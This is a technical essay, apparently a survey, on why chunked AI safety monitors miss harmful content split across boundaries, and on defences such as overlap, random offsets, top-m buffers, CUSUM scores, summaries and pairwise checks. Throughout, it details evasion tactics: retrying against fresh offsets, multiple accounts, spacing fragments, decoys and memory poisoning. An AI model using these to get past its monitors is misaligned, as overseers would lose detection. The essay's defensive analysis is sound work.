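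Models that watch video usually look only at a sample of the frames, so they can miss a short harmful scene that falls between them. Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, tested eleven defenses with five models, five attacks and three kinds of harmful content. In the overwhelming majority of the 825 combinations, the models detected under 10% of the harmful videos. All eleven defenses clean up or alter frames after sampling. One adds random padding to each image, which can't bring back a frame that the sampler skipped. Randomness helps against omission only if it affects which material the monitor reads.

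Zhu and colleagues call for guarantees about what the sampling covers, which would be the video counterpart of overlap. They also found widespread failures even when every sampled frame contained the harmful content, so better sampling alone wouldn't have fixed these systems.

Builders can at least measure how sensitive their own monitor is to boundaries. *When Knowledge Changes* (2026) tests systems that answer questions by looking up passages in a collection of documents. It cuts the documents again from a shifted starting point to expose faults caused by the old boundaries. Builders can test a monitor in the same way, by running it on one harmful text at many offsets and counting how often the verdict changes. If the verdict hardly ever changes, even for spans placed at the worst position, random offsets will add little.

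### A secret method, a secret key and a fresh draw

People often describe hidden settings and random settings as if they were the same defense, but they fail in different ways.

The simplest form of secrecy is to keep the method private, as 0DIN does with the chunk size and stride of its hosted classifier. Employees, contractors and perhaps customers learn such details over time, and replacing a leaked method can take months. Cryptographers therefore follow Kerckhoffs' principle: they assume the opponent knows the method and rely only on a secret key. Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008) proposed the same for network intrusion detection systems. Everyone may know the algorithm, but each installation has its own secret key that changes how it behaves.

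For a chunking monitor, the obvious key is an offset that the operator draws once and uses for every document. With 512-word windows there are only 512 possible offsets, or nine bits of secret, and every verdict an author observes can reveal something about the offset. An operator can replace a leaked offset in seconds, but must first discover the leak.

If each input gets a fresh random offset, that offset is useless to an attacker after the verdict, so the operator can log it and later show an auditor exactly how the monitor cut the text. The whole procedure can be public. The operator has to protect only the random number generator and, for the short time between the draw and the verdict, the offset.

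If a secret stays in use, attackers may be able to recover it. One example is the intrusion detector Anagram, which looks for byte sequences that are unusual for a given network. Attackers can pad a harmful packet with normal-looking data, so Anagram's designers suggested a randomized version that uses a secret mask to divide each packet into parts and scores the parts separately. *Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) reports that an adversary who can submit chosen inputs for a short time can recover the mask, and that knowing the mask made evasion easier than it was against Anagram without randomization.

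Long-lived random offsets can backfire in the same way. Suppose an operator replaces half-overlapping windows with two passes, draws a random offset for each once, and keeps those offsets. In 38% of such draws, boundaries from the two passes fall close enough together that a 100-word span can be placed where both passes cut it. If the offsets leak, the author can use that position every time. Half-overlapping windows have no such position, even when the operator publishes everything.

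### What chunk sizes revealed in backup services

Online backup services have had to keep chunk boundaries secret for years. Several of them split a customer's files into chunks, so that a small edit requires uploading only a few new ones, and encrypt the chunks before upload. They place the cuts according to the file's content, so the boundaries line up again after an edit. The company storing the data can't read the chunks, but it can see their sizes, and the sequence of sizes can identify a file. Anyone who can see the sizes and has a copy of a file could cut it in the same way and check whether a customer has stored it. To prevent this, some services made the cutting rule depend on secret parameters that differ between users.

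Alexeev, Percival and Zhang showed in *Chunking Attacks on File Backup Services using Content-Defined Chunking* (2025) that chunk sizes can also reveal the secret parameters. They examined Borg, Restic and Tarsnap, which is Percival's own service. For Borg and Restic, an observer may need only to see the sizes and know some of the stored files. For Tarsnap, the observer must also get the user to store files the observer has chosen.

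Tarsnap's secret had about 2⁶¹⁷² possible settings, yet Alexeev and colleagues estimate that recovering the right one would take only a few hundred hours of processor time. They attribute this weakness to the hash functions that place the boundaries, which are designed for speed, not secrecy.

Someone who knows the parameters can learn a good deal about the files from the chunk sizes. In a library of 10,000 songs, the sizes of the first two chunks identified the album in every case and the exact song in most. Alexeev and colleagues also estimate "very crudely" that about 20% of the information in a customer's genetic test results could leak if the customer pasted them into a copy of the human reference genome and backed up that file. They call this somewhat unusual, though computational geneticists do it.

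Percival told users in *Chunking attacks on Tarsnap (and others)* (2025) that their secrets were almost certainly safe. An attacker would have to persuade a user to archive material with an unusual pattern, which would be noticeable on the server. Tarsnap's release notes list two changes made on the same day. The software now pads chunks so that their sizes reveal less, and it no longer makes the kind of cut that the attack relied on.

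BorgBackup's *Chunkers* documentation now rates two of the project's fast keyed methods as "improved, but not sound". Borg also offers methods that place the boundaries with AES, a standard cipher, and nobody without the key can tell those boundaries from random ones. The two faster AES methods process about 660 megabytes per second, roughly half the speed of the fastest keyed method.

A monitor's visible behavior can reveal its boundaries even if no insider leaks them. This behavior includes which texts it blocks, how long it takes, where it interrupts a reply and which passage it quotes in a refusal. The reassurance Percival could give doesn't apply to monitors, because someone trying to evade one controls the entire text.

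In other respects, backup services are a poor guide to oversight. They must cut the same content the same way every time to recognize chunks they already hold, so they have to keep the same secret for years. A monitor can cut each text differently and discard the offset after use. It would also probably leak its boundaries more slowly, since an author usually sees one verdict per text rather than the size of every chunk. The backup research measured a loss of privacy, so it doesn't show how much harmful text a monitor with leaked boundaries would miss.

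### Twenty tries at a fresh draw

Fresh randomness has a weakness that fixed overlap lacks: an author who fails can try again and get a new draw. If each try has a chance m of slipping through, the chance that at least one of n independent tries does is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

If the monitor catches the 100-word span when, and only when, a window holds all of it, then m is 3.7% with two random passes, and 20 tries give a 53% chance of at least one miss. After 61 tries the chance is 90%. Getting it below 1% for 20 tries with random passes alone would take five passes, each a full reading of the text. Half-overlap takes two readings and, under the same assumption, catches this span on every try.

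An attacker needs far fewer tries with longer spans. With half-overlap and a random offset, no window contains the whole 400-word span 56% of the time, so an attacker who tries three times succeeds at least once with probability 91%. An operator who worries about 400-word passages should increase the overlap or lengthen the windows instead of relying on the random offset.

Failed attempts leave evidence. At a 3.7% miss rate, an author collects about 26 flags on average before the first success, and 26 flags on nearly the same text are much stronger evidence than any single verdict. An operator who suspends an account after three flagged attempts reduces the author's overall chance of success to 11%. But an author who spreads the attempts over accounts that the operator can't link gets as many attempts as before.

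Another countermeasure is to judge each text only once. The operator stores each verdict with a fingerprint of the text and returns the same verdict if the text is submitted again. Alternatively, the operator can compute the offset from a secret key and the text, so that identical texts always get identical boundaries. This brings back a long-lived secret, but one that can be far larger than nine bits. With a sound cryptographic function, learning the offset for one text doesn't help predict the offset for another. The backup services' experience is a good reason to use a standard cryptographic function here rather than a fast hash.

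Either version stops only exact resubmissions. Changing a single word produces a new draw of boundaries, so the operator also has to recognize near copies, for instance by ignoring spacing and punctuation. Repeating the first verdict also means that someone whose harmless document was flagged because of an unlucky cut can no longer fix the problem by sending it again, and needs a person to appeal to.

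Operators can make flags permanent and passes provisional, and check stored material again later with new offsets. *Maintaining Random Assignments under Adversarial Dynamics* (2026) analyzes a related problem, in which an adversary can force a system to redo its random choices until one turns out badly. The paper proposes that the system make further draws of its own after each forced one, at intervals that roughly double, and proves that this limits the adversary's gain to a factor that grows only with the logarithm of time. The theorem is about load in systems that assign objects at random, not about monitoring, but operators could easily copy the schedule. If the shortest interval is two to four days, a document gets six or seven rechecks in its first year.

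If each recheck makes two passes with random boundaries, a 100-word span that got through once has a 3.7% chance of getting through the next check. Catching it then may be soon enough for archives, training data and logs of AI agents, but it is little help for a chat reply that the user has already read.

Less informative feedback slows down both kinds of attacker. A refusal can leave out the offending passage, and a system can return every verdict after the same delay so that timing reveals nothing. This matters most for an operator who keeps a long-lived secret. With fresh offsets, an attacker has no fixed boundary to learn but still gains from knowing which attempt worked. In a chat, the model's answer reveals whether an attempt worked, whereas a reviewer who reads logs afterwards can keep the verdict private. Vague refusals make it harder for people with harmless documents to understand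 or contest a decision, so whoever handles their appeals needs access to the flagged window and the offset that produced it.

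## Carrying a memory of suspicious fragments

A monitor that carries a memory from piece to piece can connect sentences that are pages apart, even though neither overlap nor random boundaries can put them in the same piece. After each piece, the monitor gives a verdict and updates the memory. Designs differ in what the memory holds.

| Memory | Update after each piece | Storage | How evidence gets lost |
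|---|---|---|---|
| Last m pieces | Add the new piece and drop the oldest | m pieces | Any m later pieces push it out |
| m most suspicious pieces | Add the new piece if it outscores the lowest entry, and drop that entry | m pieces and their scores | m higher-scoring pieces push it out |
| Running score | Add the new piece's score, after subtracting an allowance or shrinking the old total | One number | Harmless pieces drain the total, and the wording is gone at once |
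| Written summary | A model rewrites the summary in light of the new piece | Usually a few hundred words | The model omits or rewords a detail |

### Recent pieces or suspicious pieces

If the family newsletter is split into 512-word windows, the sentences that give away Ana's party fall in roughly the 2nd, 7th and 12th windows. A monitor that keeps the last ten windows still has the boathouse booking and the birthday when it reaches the parking notice, but one more window of recipes between the booking and the parking notice would push the booking out. In general, a monitor that keeps the last m windows has nothing older left after m harmless ones, however suspicious the older text was. An author who wants to clear the monitor's memory needs only a rough idea of m and doesn't have to know where the window boundaries fall.

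Suppose the monitor instead keeps the ten most suspicious windows. It scores the booking 0.2, the birthday 0.3, the parking notice 0.5 and each window of recipes 0.05. The recipe windows score lower than the other three, so even a thousand pages of recipes won't displace them. The monitor drops the booking only once ten windows score above 0.2.

Real scores are noisy, and some harmless pieces look worse than a carefully worded fragment. If a share p of harmless pieces outscores the fragment, a memory that holds m pieces drops it after about m/p harmless ones. In a memory of 30 pieces, a fragment that looks worse than 99% of harmless text stays for about 3,000 harmless pieces, and one that looks worse than 90% stays for about 300. A fragment that looks average stays for about 60, only twice as long as in a rolling window. An author can also add decoys that look bad but break no rule, though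 a stream of them may itself attract attention.

For a finished document, this memory adds little reading. The monitor scores all 64 windows of the running example and then reads the ten worst together, for a total of 74. A monitor that must be able to intervene midway through the document has to reread the buffer whenever its contents change. If the scores come in random order, that happens about 28 times, and the total rises to nearly five readings of the text.

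Storing ten full windows also dilutes the three sentences again, since they make up about 1% of the 5,120 words. Storing only the sentence or two that raised each window's score would help, if the scorer can identify them.

### Thirty prompts per user

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of buffer against decomposition attacks in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, which first appeared in June 2025 as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*. The researchers wrote questions that safety-trained models refuse, and had a small model split each into innocent-looking parts. For comparison, the same model split questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge that leading models almost never refuse to answer. The monitor had to tell the two kinds of parts apart, which is hard because they cover similar topics.

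The main measure is again the chance that a harmful case scores above a harmless one. Judging one prompt at a time, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60, little better than guessing. Training it on a fifth of the test material raised the score to 0.76.

For the buffer defense, Brown and colleagues simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 prompts. The trained Llama Guard rated how suspicious each prompt was, and the buffer kept the 30 most suspicious, or all of them if there were fewer. A classifier then read the buffer, ordered from most to least suspicious, and labeled the user harmful or harmless. With the trained Llama Guard as that classifier, the score rose from 0.76 for judging prompts singly to 0.79 with the buffer. Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, was worse at judging single prompts but improved more with the buffer, from 0.71 to 0.86.

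These gains may overstate the value of reading prompts together. In each pair, the lower figure is for single prompts and the higher one is for users, who each offer up to 30 chances to find something suspicious. Scoring each user by their most suspicious prompt would be a fairer baseline.

Brown and colleagues then mixed in harmless prompts. A rolling window of 30 prompts worked as long as at least one prompt in ten was harmful, but failed once harmless prompts filled it. They report precision, the share of flags that are correct, at the threshold that catches 90% of harmful cases.

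| Share of prompts that are harmful | Precision, single prompts | Precision, top-30 buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

The buffer's steady precision is weaker evidence than it seems. When harmful prompts become rarer, precision on single prompts has to fall unless the classifier improves. But the buffer flags users, and harmful users need not become rarer when each sends more harmless prompts. A monitor that flagged everyone would also have steady precision, equal to the share of harmful users in the test. And if these users too sent at most 400 prompts each, then at a rate of one harmful prompt in 4,000, at least 90% of the "harmful" users sent none.

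More than four in five of the buffer's flags were wrong at every setting. Brown and colleagues call this the false-positive rate, but a builder would need to know the share of harmless users who were flagged, which is a different figure. They conclude that harmless distractors still raise false positives for every classifier they tried. Their result supports using a top-m buffer rather than a rolling window, but it doesn't show that the buffer is accurate enough to block users automatically.

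### Adding up weak signals

A running score takes far less storage than a buffer. The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. If zᵢ is the suspicion score of piece i and k is an allowance for the suspicion that harmless text normally arouses, the running score is

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + zᵢ − k), starting from S₀ = 0.

The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. In the running example, k = 0.2, h = 1.0, harmless windows score 0.1, and a stateless monitor would flag only windows that score at least 0.7.

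| Window | Score | Change | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30 | 0.1 each | −0.1 each | 0 |
| 31 | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| 32 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.5 |
| 33 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 34 | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0.7 |
| 35 | 0.6 | +0.4 | 1.1 (alarm) |

No window reaches 0.7, so the stateless monitor passes the text, but the running score crosses its threshold at window 35. The score can't fall below zero, so the 30 harmless windows at the start can't offset later suspicious ones. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses CUSUM to detect when a model's reasoning becomes confident, gives the general reason. The running score equals the largest total over all possible starting points, so the method in effect picks the start that makes the recent evidence look strongest.

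Averaging the scores dilutes the suspicious windows. If the remaining windows are harmless, the 64 scores average 0.125, barely above the 0.1 of an entirely harmless text. In a text ten times as long, the same four windows would raise the average to only 0.103, while the running score would still reach 1.1 at the same place.

Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, points out that a weighted average can't exceed the highest score in it. Twenty turns that each score 0.5 still average 0.5, so a threshold of 0.7 never catches them. Corll's alternative for chat filters starts with the highest single-turn score and adds 0.45 times the share of turns that matched a suspicious pattern, plus bonuses for variety, escalation and repetition. Four turns that each score 0.5 then score 0.95 together.

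But the share of matching turns is itself an average, so harmless turns dilute it. With six harmless turns added, the same conversation scores 0.68 and passes, unless one of the bonuses applies. Corll found that harmless opening turns contributed to 15 of the 54 misses in the test results.

The formula caught 90.8% of 588 attack conversations and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless ones. Corll had built most of the attacks from sentences in the categories the patterns were written to find. The formula caught none of the attacks in two collections that used innocuous language, because a running score can add up only what the scorer detects in each piece.

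### Pauses, baselines and decay

CUSUM works best when suspicious pieces come close together. In the example, a window that scores 0.5 adds 0.3 to the total, and three harmless windows remove it. Ana's party would never cause an alarm, because the booking adds nothing, the birthday adds only 0.1, and the windows before the parking notice bring the total back to zero. An author who knows the allowance can space the fragments far enough apart to avoid an alarm.

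A lower allowance drains the running score more slowly but lets harmless text build up. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) subtracts exactly the average score of harmless conversations. Harmless text then adds nothing on average, but the running score still tends to drift upward because it can't go below zero. After n pieces, it is typically about 0.8√n times the standard deviation of a single piece's score, or 6.4 times after 64 pieces. This hardly matters in chats of a few turns, but for long documents the allowance should be clearly above the harmless average.

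Yan and colleagues' detector reads a model's internal activity during a chat, turns each reading into a risk score and adds up the scores with CUSUM. On three sets of multi-turn attacks, it scored 0.91 to 0.92 on the measure Brown and colleagues used, against 0.65 to 0.82 for five guards that judge each turn separately. It raised the alarm on average just over one turn before the model gave in, with 7% to 8% false positives. CUSUM explains only part of this performance, because Yan and colleagues trained the detector on conversations from the same collections and each reading already reflects the whole conversation so far. Removing one component at a time showed that CUSUM mainly suppressed false alarms, while a component that simulates possible next turns made the alarms earlier.

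The right allowance can also change over time. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as a trade-off between false alarms and delay. It warns that fixed baselines may be inadequate when agents learn or inputs change in response to the monitor.

Some monitors let old evidence fade instead of subtracting an allowance. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *HRGuard*, use the rule

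cₜ = max(0, 0.85 cₜ₋₁ + rₜ),

where rₜ is the risk score of turn t. Each turn removes 15% of the old total, so after 30 turns that score zero, less than 1% is left. Thirty harmless pieces therefore erase this memory almost as thoroughly as they empty a 30-piece rolling window. Fading suits cases where old evidence really does become less relevant. It does not suit documents, because a sentence on page two matters as much on page fifteen as on page three.

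### A running score with nothing to add

HRGuard is meant to stop AI assistants from helping people manipulate partners or dates. It intervenes if a single turn scores at least 5, if the running score reaches 6, or if a hard rule applies, such as one for requests involving financial grooming. Tan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 five-turn conversations, half with a manipulator and half with a possible victim. In the main setup, HRGuard skips the conversations with possible victims, so it can intervene in at most 50% of all conversations.

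Across four assistant models, the hard rules alone triggered on 43.7% to 47.2% of conversations and the full system on 46.3% to 50.0%, a gain of 1.8 to 4.0 percentage points. The running score was not needed for this gain, since a threshold on single turns, with no memory, triggered exactly as often as the full system.

This happened because manipulators in the test conversations soon asked openly for harmful help. Their turns typically scored around 13 to 15, far above the single-turn threshold of 5. In a conversation of five equally risky turns, the running score can catch something the single-turn threshold misses only if each turn scores between about 1.6 and 5, and the benchmark evidently had few such conversations. HRGuard's result is therefore not evidence against cumulative scoring where every signal is weak. It does show that a system with a memory can do well on a multi-turn benchmark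 without the memory contributing anything, so builders should always test their monitor with the memory switched off.

Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Firewall*, reject running scores. Their system asks a model four separate questions, such as whether the conversation is escalating toward harm, and blocks if any answer indicates danger. On 50 conversations that split up a harmful goal, 2% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 20% against a monitor that used a fading running score. On 50 attacks written by people, the figures were 14% and 40%. Guida and colleagues built the running-score monitor from a published description and set its constants by hand. Their escalation question also has the advantage of using the full transcript, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the evidence is combined.

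### Summaries that the monitor writes itself

A written summary can record details that a number can't, such as someone booking a boathouse, and connect them with what comes later. *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) uses such summaries to monitor AI agents. The program cuts the record of the agent's work into chunks of fixed size. For each chunk, the monitor receives the user's original request, the summary so far and the new excerpt. It then writes a new summary and a suspicion score for everything the agent has done up to that point. For the first chunk, the monitor receives a note that there is no summary yet.

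The monitor reads one chunk and one short summary at each step, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. However, it must select what to keep before it has read the later text that shows what matters. On page two of the newsletter, a free boathouse is one of many bits of family news, and a sensible summary would leave it out. The book summaries by Wu and colleagues lost clues in this way.

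A detail that makes it into the summary also has to survive every rewrite. If each rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping it, the detail has a 60% chance of surviving ten rewrites and a 4% chance of surviving 63. Builders can avoid this decay by letting the model add notes but not delete them, although the memory then grows with the text.

### How much a one-pass reader must remember

Some growth is unavoidable if the monitor has to catch every possible combination. The proof comes from the theory of data streams, which studies programs that read a long input once with too little memory to store it. Tim Roughgarden's lecture notes, *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), explain that such programs can estimate how many different items a stream contains using very little memory, but can't reliably tell whether any item occurs twice without much more.

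Suppose each piece of a text mentions one of n topics, and the text is harmful exactly when some topic appears in both halves. Alice has a list of topics for the first half, and Bob has one for the second. Determining whether their lists share a topic is called the set disjointness problem. To solve it, Alice writes a piece for each of her topics, runs the monitor on them and sends Bob a copy of the monitor's memory. Bob continues the run with pieces on his topics. If the monitor is always right, it flags the text exactly when the lists overlap, so the memory must contain enough information about Alice's list to determine whether it overlaps with Bob's.

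Alice has 2ⁿ possible lists. If the memory has fewer than n bits, two different lists must leave it in the same state. Some topic is on only one of these lists. If Bob's list contains only that topic, the right answer is "harmful" for one of Alice's lists and "harmless" for the other, but the monitor gives the same verdict for both. So the memory needs at least n bits and has to grow in proportion to the number of possible topics and pieces.

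Even if the monitor can use randomness and make occasional mistakes, its memory must still grow in proportion to n, a result that *Almost Optimal Streaming Algorithms for Coverage Problems* (2016) credits to Razborov and to Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger. The argument in *Space Complexity Dichotomies for Subgraph Finding Problems in the Streaming Model* (2026) shows that reading the input p times can reduce this requirement by at most a factor of about p.

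English text carries roughly one bit of information per letter, so a 200-word summary holds about 1,000 bits. If any of 10,000 details in a long record might form a harmful pair with a later one, no 200-word summary can keep track of them all, whichever model writes it. A more capable model can better predict which details will matter, but an adversary can choose details that the model wrongly predicts won't matter.

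The limit applies to arbitrary pairs, so there are several ways around it. If the dangerous combinations are known in advance, a monitor needs to store only which of their parts have appeared. For a surprise party, that might be three bits, for the place, the date and the secrecy. A top-m buffer relies on fragments looking somewhat more suspicious than ordinary text. A guarantee that a match exists also makes the problem much easier. *Tight Bounds for Lp Samplers, Finding Duplicates in Streams, and Related Problems* (2010) shows that finding a repeated item in a stream certain to contain one takes memory that grows only with the square of the logarithm of n. A monitor has no such guarantee, since most of the texts it reads are harmless.

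The limit means a fixed summary can't replace the full text. An operator can still keep all of it on disk for almost nothing, since ten thousand bits are little more than a kilobyte.

### When the text misleads the memory

A passage that gets a false statement into the memory can distort every later verdict, whereas one that misleads a stateless monitor causes only one mistake. Summaries are especially vulnerable because a model writes them while reading the suspect text. If the newsletter mentions that the boathouse is for a work event, the summary may record this as a fact, and the monitor may then dismiss the parking notice.

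The best measurements come from AI assistants that store information about their users, not from monitors. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added 360 plainly worded false statements to the memory of one such assistant, about 1.2% of its contents, and the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. A filter that checks every new entry had caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test, but it rejected none of the 360 statements, because they contained no instructions or suspicious phrases and nothing in their wording showed that they were false.

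Memory can also go wrong without an attacker. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) had AI agents hold ordinary 24-turn conversations, then examined what the agents had written into their long-term files. One-off preferences had turned into standing permissions, such as permission to act without asking for confirmation. On a scale of harmful changes, these conversations scored 3.9 to 6.7 across four models, about the same as conversations with a planted instruction. A monitor's summary could drift in the same way, from "the user had a good reason this time" to "requests of this kind are fine".

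The proposed defense compares the files before and after each conversation, has a separate model check every change, and undoes the dangerous ones. This reduced the harm score to nearly zero but also undid many harmless changes. A monitor could check changes to its summary in the same way, especially when a rewrite removes or softens a suspicious entry.

Verbatim excerpts prevent much of this distortion. The memory holds the exact sentence and its page instead of a summary like "booking explained", so a later check can reassess the original wording. The memory can also include the model's conclusions, each with a pointer to the words it is based on. Ten 20-word excerpts take up only 200 words.

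Each entry should also record its provenance, meaning who supplied the text, through which channel and when. Ordinary software has to write these fields, because a model that has just read hostile text might get them wrong. The fields preserve the difference between "the user is a nurse" and "the user says they are a nurse". One of the four questions in Guida and colleagues' system is about such claims of authority, and the system blocked 12 of 16 attacks that relied on them. Karunanidhi also discusses Louck's argument that an attacker can hide a statement's origin by getting an agent to summarize it, so that it looks like the agent's own knowledge. Copying the provenance of every source into the summary makes this harder.

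Karunanidhi's results suggest that giving untrusted entries less weight would be a mistake. The system ranked stored entries by how well they matched the question, with a bonus for trusted sources. At its original setting the bonus made no measurable difference, because the false statements repeated the wording of the questions and so matched them too closely. A larger bonus raised accuracy under attack from 30% to 47.5%, but only by excluding untrusted entries altogether. When the right answers themselves came from an untrusted source, accuracy fell from 86% to 4%. A monitor that excluded untrusted entries would fail, since the text it has to judge comes from the person or agent under suspicion. Retrieval should therefore ignore provenance, and the monitor should use it when interpreting the entries.

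Karunanidhi proposes limiting how much of the retrieved material may come from untrusted sources, but has not built this. A top-m buffer could similarly reserve some slots for each session or each part of a document, so that a burst of decoys in one of them can't fill the buffer.

A monitor that stores excerpts verbatim rereads any instructions aimed at it every time it consults its memory. Guida and colleagues acknowledge that their overseer reads text an attacker controls and that they did not test whether such text can take it over. Running scores are less exposed because a passage can affect them only through its own score, though a passage that the scorer wrongly rates as harmless still gets through.

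## Checking the pieces against one another

A monitor that carries a memory has to predict which details will matter later. When the whole text is already available, a builder can avoid this by comparing the pieces directly with one another. The main difficulty is the number of possible combinations, so most designs first find related pieces and compare only those.

### Extract, match, judge

First, a model reads each piece and lists details that might matter when combined with another piece, such as claims, names, dates, instructions and movements of data. In the family newsletter, it lists "boathouse free on Saturday evening" from page two, "Ana turns forty on Saturday" from page nine, and "park behind the mill so she won't see the cars" from page fifteen. A program then matches entries that may belong together, such as those that share a name or a date. Finally, a judge reads the matched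 entries side by side and applies an explicit rule for what counts as inconsistent or jointly harmful.

The model that makes the lists processes one piece at a time, so it can't identify which details will matter later. It should list every detail of the chosen kinds and leave the judge to decide whether anything is suspicious.

A general rule can catch contradictions by flagging any two entries that give different values for the same property of the same thing at the same time. Harm from combined entries has no such general definition, so the operator has to list the combinations to prevent. In the party example, a rule might flag any set of entries that together reveal a place, a date and an attempt to keep something from Ana.

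Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, built a check of this kind for contradictions in long stories written by language models. Their program extracts passages that cover five kinds of detail, including timeline, characters and setting. It compares the passages in pairs, labels each pair consistent or contradictory, and records both quotations with their positions and the reason for the label. On 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, it found 550 of the errors, and 88% of its reports were correct. Professional web novelists who read the same stories found 171 of the errors.

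In the stories that models wrote without planted errors, a contradiction about geography was on average 31% of the story's length away from the fact it contradicted. In a 9,000-word story, that is about 2,800 words, or more than five 512-word windows, which is too far for any reasonable overlap to cover.

### The cost of every pair and every triple

A builder who doesn't trust the matching step can have the judge read every combination of windows. Suppose the judge reads eight at a time in the running example, which has 64 windows of 512 words.

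There are 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs of windows, and a group of eight contains 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 of them, so covering every pair takes at least 2,016 / 28 = 72 group readings. At eight windows each, the judge reads 576 windows, nine times as many as in a single pass. A builder can achieve this minimum by arranging the windows in an eight-by-eight grid and reading the eight rows, the eight columns, and seven more sets of eight groups that cross the grid at a slant. This arrangement, called an affine plane, puts every pair in exactly one group.

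Covering every triple takes far more readings. There are 41,664 triples and a group contains 56, so covering them all takes at least 744 readings, or 93 times a single pass. The true minimum is slightly higher because any two windows must appear with each of the other 62, and a group containing both has room for only six others. Each pair must therefore share at least 11 groups, which raises the total to at least 792 readings, or 99 times a single pass.

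Random regrouping is an alternative that takes less compute. Each regrouping puts a window with seven of the other 63, so a given pair shares a group with probability 7/63, or 1/9. If it does, a given third window is in the same group with probability 6/62, so a given triple shares a group with probability 1/9 × 6/62, or 1/93.

| Method | Words read, relative to the text | Pairs read together | Triples read together |
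|---|---|---|---|
| One random grouping | 1× | 11% | 1.1% |
| Nine random groupings | 9× | 65% | 9.3% |
| Nine planned groupings | 9× | 100% | 9.7% |
| Every triple in groups of eight | at least 93× | 100% | 100% |
| The whole text in one reading | 1× | 100% | 100% |

The single reading in the last row takes less computation than reading the text in groups. Even the part of a model's computation that grows with the square of the input length is 12.5% larger for 72 readings of 4,096 words than for one reading of 32,768. The argument for groups is that a longer text dilutes a harmful passage, making it easier to miss. The guards that Chen and colleagues tested caught 44% of harmful passages in 4,096-word texts and 23% in 32,768-word texts. But groups also give the judge 72 chances to raise a false alarm. If each reading had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 52% of harmless texts would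 trigger at least one.

Comparing the extracted lists takes much less reading than regrouping the full text. If each window yields ten entries of 20 words, all 64 lists come to 12,800 words, which a judge can read together. Including the pass that made the lists, the total reading is about 1.4 times the length of the text. The judge can then compare details from any of the windows, provided that the lists include the right ones.

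A schedule that checks every pair of windows together can be public, because knowing it doesn't help an author keep two fragments apart. It also brings together the halves of a span that a boundary has cut. A single fixed grouping has neither property, because an author who knows it can put two fragments in windows that are never checked together.

### What no small group can reveal

Checking every pair of pieces can still miss harm that needs three. Suppose three relatives each print a 0 or a 1 in the newsletter, and the party is on if the sum is even. They choose the numbers so that any two look like independent coin flips whether or not the party is on. A judge who reads only two of the numbers therefore has to guess. A later step could work out the answer if each reading passed on the numbers themselves, but that step would then be checking all three together.

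In *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026), the general limit takes the form of an exact bound on balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags and the share of harmless cases that it passes, so guessing scores 50%. Let P₀ be the distribution of what the monitor sees in harmless cases and P₁ the distribution in harmful ones. The total variation distance TV(P₀, P₁) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to any one event. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For every monitor,

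balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁).

The bound holds because, if A is the set of inputs that the monitor passes, the monitor's balanced accuracy is ½ + ½ [P₀(A) − P₁(A)], and the difference in brackets can't exceed the total variation distance between P₀ and P₁. Xu states the bound for monitors that read one transcript, but the argument works for any input, including a group of chunks. If every group of fewer than k pieces has the same distribution in harmful and harmless texts, a judge that reads fewer than k pieces at a time can't beat chance on any reading, whatever model it uses.

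Most real fragments are less balanced than the three numbers. The booking and the birthday suggest a party even without the parking notice, so a monitor that reads pairs will catch some three-part harm. The bound also covers these intermediate cases. At a distance of 0.2, the best possible monitor has a balanced accuracy of 60%.

### A second transcript and a rule

Xu then measured how language models perform on a task where a single transcript contains no usable information. A customer of a shared service asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant gives one. The monitor has to decide whether the detail belongs to this customer or leaked from another customer. Each of 40 kinds of detail has four interchangeable values, and a coin flip decides which of two values is the customer's own, so transcripts with and without a leak have the same distribution.

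The system gets a second transcript by running the request again with the other customer's data changed. Under the rule, the monitor blocks if the stated value differs between the two runs. The table gives average balanced accuracy for up to nine models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind current models.

| What the monitor received | Without the rule | With the rule |
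|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% (told to imagine a second run) |
| Two transcripts | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One transcript and the customer's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

With one transcript, the models did as well as the bound permits. Imagining the second run didn't help, because the imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time and usually repeated the value already shown. When given a second transcript without the rule, the models still didn't use most of the information.

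Individual models varied widely around these averages, scoring from 70% to 100% with two transcripts and the rule. Xu also tested agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns, with the answer placed in the middle. Single-transcript scores stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length. With two transcripts and the rule, two of the seven models tested lost up to 39 points between the shortest and longest sessions, and the other five held steady or improved.

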